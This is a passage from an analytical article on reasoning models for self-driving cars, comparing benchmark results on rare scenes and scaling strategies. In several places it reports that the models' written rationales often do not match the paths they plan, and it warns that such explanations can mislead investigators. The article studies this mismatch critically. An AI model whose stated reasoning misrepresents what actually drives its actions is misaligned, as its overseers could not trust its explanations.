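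*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert uses the first network's stored data on the images, the movement and the rationale all at once, at every layer. This design allows it to plan from the images and largely ignore the rationale.

### NVIDIA's measured gains

In NVIDIA's own experiment, researchers trained one version of the model to produce rationales and paths and another to produce only paths, using the same recordings. Each version proposed six paths per scene, and the researchers measured how far the closest one was, on average, from the recorded drive. The rationales cut this error from 0.834 to 0.794 metres in ordinary scenes and from 0.994 to 0.868 metres in difficult ones. The gain was larger in difficult scenes, as we'd expect if limited understanding causes many of the failures there. However, the error counts only the best of the six paths, which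 a real car couldn't identify in advance.

NVIDIA also tested both versions in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives in 3D. With rationales, the car left the road in 11% of 75 difficult scenes, down from 17% without them. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, which NVIDIA calls a 25% reduction. But the margins of error are 3 and 2 percentage points, and a one-point difference is less than one of the 75 scenes. The distance driven per event that was the car's fault hardly changed.

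Further training with rewards gave a more interesting result:

| Training | Quality of rationale (0 to 5) | Match between rationale and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for good rationales | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Rewards for good rationales and for matching them | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| The same two rewards plus one for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

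Rewarding good rationales alone made the model's paths match its rationales less often. Adding a reward for safety then cut close encounters by about 40%, with almost no change in the rationales or in how closely the paths followed the recorded drives. Better understanding evidently wasn't enough to make the model drive safely, which is some evidence that safety needs its own training. But NVIDIA doesn't separate familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones here, so the result doesn't show that safety generalizes less well than driving skill.

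### KITScenes LongTail

A team led by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology first released the second collection, KITScenes LongTail, in March 2026. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 nine-second scenes from German roads, including road closures, accidents, roadworks, bad weather and overtaking above 100 km/h. Each scene comes with an instruction, such as to overtake a particular truck.

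Their multi-maneuver score compares a planned path with several reference paths. A path gets 10 for matching the expert's, 7 for making the right maneuver at the wrong speed, 4 for being reasonable but ignoring the instruction, 1 for leaving the road, and 0 for crashing. A jerky or winding path loses up to 2 points. An imperfect match gets a fraction of the score, so a path with a similarity of 0.75 to the wrong-speed reference gets 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. A path that resembles none of the references usually gets 3.5.

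Wagner and colleagues tested models that had not trained on these scenes. They also removed the reasoning from the four models that use it:

| Model | Reasoning | Score | Score with reasoning removed | Scenes in which path fully matches reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | No | 2.74 | | |
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | | |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | | |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 3.30 | 29% |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 3.85 | 39% |
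| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 4.81 | 16% |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 5.10 | 14% |

They conclude that reasoning models generalize better to rare scenes. Three of the four reasoning models beat every conventional model, but the fourth, AutoVLA, scored below two conventional ones. The written reasoning also can't explain the advantage, because both Alpamayo models did slightly better without it. The Alpamayo models' training data may explain more, since NVIDIA had about 80,000 hours of recorded driving for the first one, far more than most researchers can use. Learning to write rationales might also have improved the network in ways that remain when it drives without writing them.

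### When the words and the path disagree

Wagner and colleagues used a small language program to extract the steering and acceleration described in each model's reasoning for the first three seconds and for the last two. They then checked these four actions against the model's planned path. In one example, the reasoning described a closure on the right side of the lane and a plan to slow down and steer left, but the planned path went straight on at the same speed.

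Across ten models, including general-purpose ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna, all four actions matched in only 3% to 50% of scenes. Requiring all four to match is a strict test. Alpamayo 2 passed it in 14% of scenes, although 56% of its individual actions matched.

The actions the driving models described in words were usually better than the paths they planned. When Wagner and colleagues fed the described actions into a simple model of a car's movement, the average score improved for eight of the ten driving models. The exceptions were the two Alpamayo models, which drove best in the test and planned better paths than the ones they described. When the researchers made Alpamayo's reasoning nonsensical, it still planned mostly sensible paths.

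The words have some influence on the driving. *VLADriveBench* (2026) reports that inserting text about braking shortened Alpamayo's paths, while text about accelerating lengthened them and could cause crashes. Those tests used the CARLA simulator, whose images are unlike Alpamayo's training data, so the model probably relied on the text more than it would on a real road.

Training can reduce the mismatch between a model's decision and the path it plans. An early version of DriveMA decided to accelerate at a green light but then planned to stay almost still. Zheng and colleagues added a reward for consistency, which raised agreement between decision and path from 88.5% to 98.8%. The overall score rose slightly, but the Spotlight score fell from 7.146 to 7.029. Consistency does not make a car safer when the decision is bad. When they also rewarded the model for making the right decision, the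 Spotlight score rose to 7.251.

### What a mismatch implies

A model that describes a hazard correctly and then drives into it may not have used the description to plan its path, just as TransFuser++ may not have used its marking of the vehicle in the simulator. Such a crash is therefore less clear evidence of a safety-specific failure than it appears.

Wagner and colleagues mostly blame the step that turns a decision into a path. A general-purpose model may correctly decide to slow down for roadworks but still be bad at writing the coordinates of a car that is slowing down. This is a competence gap, because the model can't carry out its own plan. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) points to another possible gap, which is that Alpamayo 1.5 rarely or never writes that it will pull over, as cars often have to do for an ambulance.

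Some mismatches could still be specific to safety, but Wagner and colleagues don't pair each rare scene with a routine version or count missed stops separately from missed lane changes. Most reasoning models average about 4, which they say suggests that the typical path is safe but ignores the instruction. This is doubtful because both Alpamayo models have a median score of 3.5, the usual score for a path that resembles none of the references.

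These results partly support both sides of the dispute over capabilities and alignment. Eight of the ten models were better at describing the right action than at planning it, which fits Beren Millidge's view that judgment generalizes further than the ability to act. But recognizing the right action did not make the models take it, which is closer to Soares's concern.

A written rationale could also mislead crash investigators. It is easier to read than a neural network's internal data, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that such explanations can hide how the model chose its action. Investigators would have to test whether changing the rationale changes the model's chosen path before treating the rationale as the cause of that path.

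### More data, more reasoning or a search for failures

Companies disagree about how to make cars handle rare situations. One approach is to increase the amount of data and the size of the models, and NVIDIA reports that its errors fell steadily as it did both.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, argue that this is far too slow. Both work at Mobileye, which sells driving technology, and their post promotes one of its tools. They start from the common finding that a model's error shrinks roughly as *n*^−α, where *n* is the amount of data and α is usually below 0.1. Cutting the error by a factor of 10,000 would then take

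10,000^(1/0.1) = 10⁴⁰

times as much data, which nobody could collect. NVIDIA's results fit a small exponent. Making its model 14 times larger cut the path error by 11%, which corresponds to an α of about 0.04 for model size. But part of that error can never disappear, because a scene often has several good paths and the recording contains only one. The error in one particular kind of scene could also fall much faster than the average.

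Motional, another self-driving company, emphasizes reasoning more. *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026) argues that nobody can write a protocol for every edge case, so a car must be able to reason through unfamiliar situations. Motional has assembled 20,000 rare clips with 247,000 notes on what mattered in each scene and why. Kannan gives no measurements of how much safer this makes a car, and the KITScenes results suggest that better reasoning won't help much unless the car's path depends on it.

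Mobileye's alternative is to search for failures directly. Its tool, Meteor, examines a model's errors and proposes a description of what they have in common, for example that the model misses pedestrians whose legs are hidden. It then retrieves or generates many similar scenes. If the model keeps failing on them, they become training data. In mathematical terms, the aim is to minimize

the maximum, over all kinds of scene, of the average error within that kind,

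instead of the average error over all driving. This addresses the problem that Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity, because a rare kind of scene no longer counts for less. Mobileye has published no failure rates from before and after using the tool.

DriveMA's results give some support to concentrating training on hard scenes. Training with rewards on 479 human-rated scenes raised the model's score by 0.20, while training on 240,000 questions and answers about driving raised it by 0.09. However, the reward was the benchmark's own score, so part of the gain may come from learning what the raters like.

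A search like Mobileye's should work best on competence gaps, where someone can label the right answer and the model gets it wrong. It could also find safety-specific failures, but it would probably miss a specification gap. If the designers ranked clearing the way for a school bus above waiting for it, as Waymo did, the labels might contain the same mistake, and the search would find no error.

### Why recorded scenes cannot show whether a car would crash

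When a model is tested on a recording, its plan has no effect on what happens next. Researchers call this open-loop testing. If the model steers slightly too far left, it never has to handle the view from the wrong position, as it would in a closed-loop test such as Fail2Drive. It also can't correct a bad plan a tenth of a second later, and other road users can't react to what it does. Xu and colleagues accepted these limits because realistic sensor simulation takes too much computing power.

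The scoring adds uncertainty because, at higher speeds, Waymo's rules allow a path to be as much as 7.2 metres ahead of the rated one after five seconds. If a path with the top rating of 10 stops 3 metres short of a fallen scooter, a path that ends 6 metres further on can also score 10, even though the car would have hit the scooter.

Both teams have checked their scores against simulators. The supplement to *WOD-E2E* reports that the path with the best Waymo score was also the best in simulation in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for the path closest to the recorded drive. The multi-maneuver score correlates at 0.59 with a closed-loop driving score, so it accounts for only about a third of the variation in that score.

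In Seo and Joa's experiments with Alpamayo 1.5, tests on recorded scenes and in simulation gave opposite results. On recorded scenes, removing the rationale brought the model's paths 3.3% closer to the recorded drives. When the model controlled the car in 300 simulated scenes, it was at fault in 13 collisions with the rationale and 21 without it. That difference could be chance, since each version drove each scene only once.
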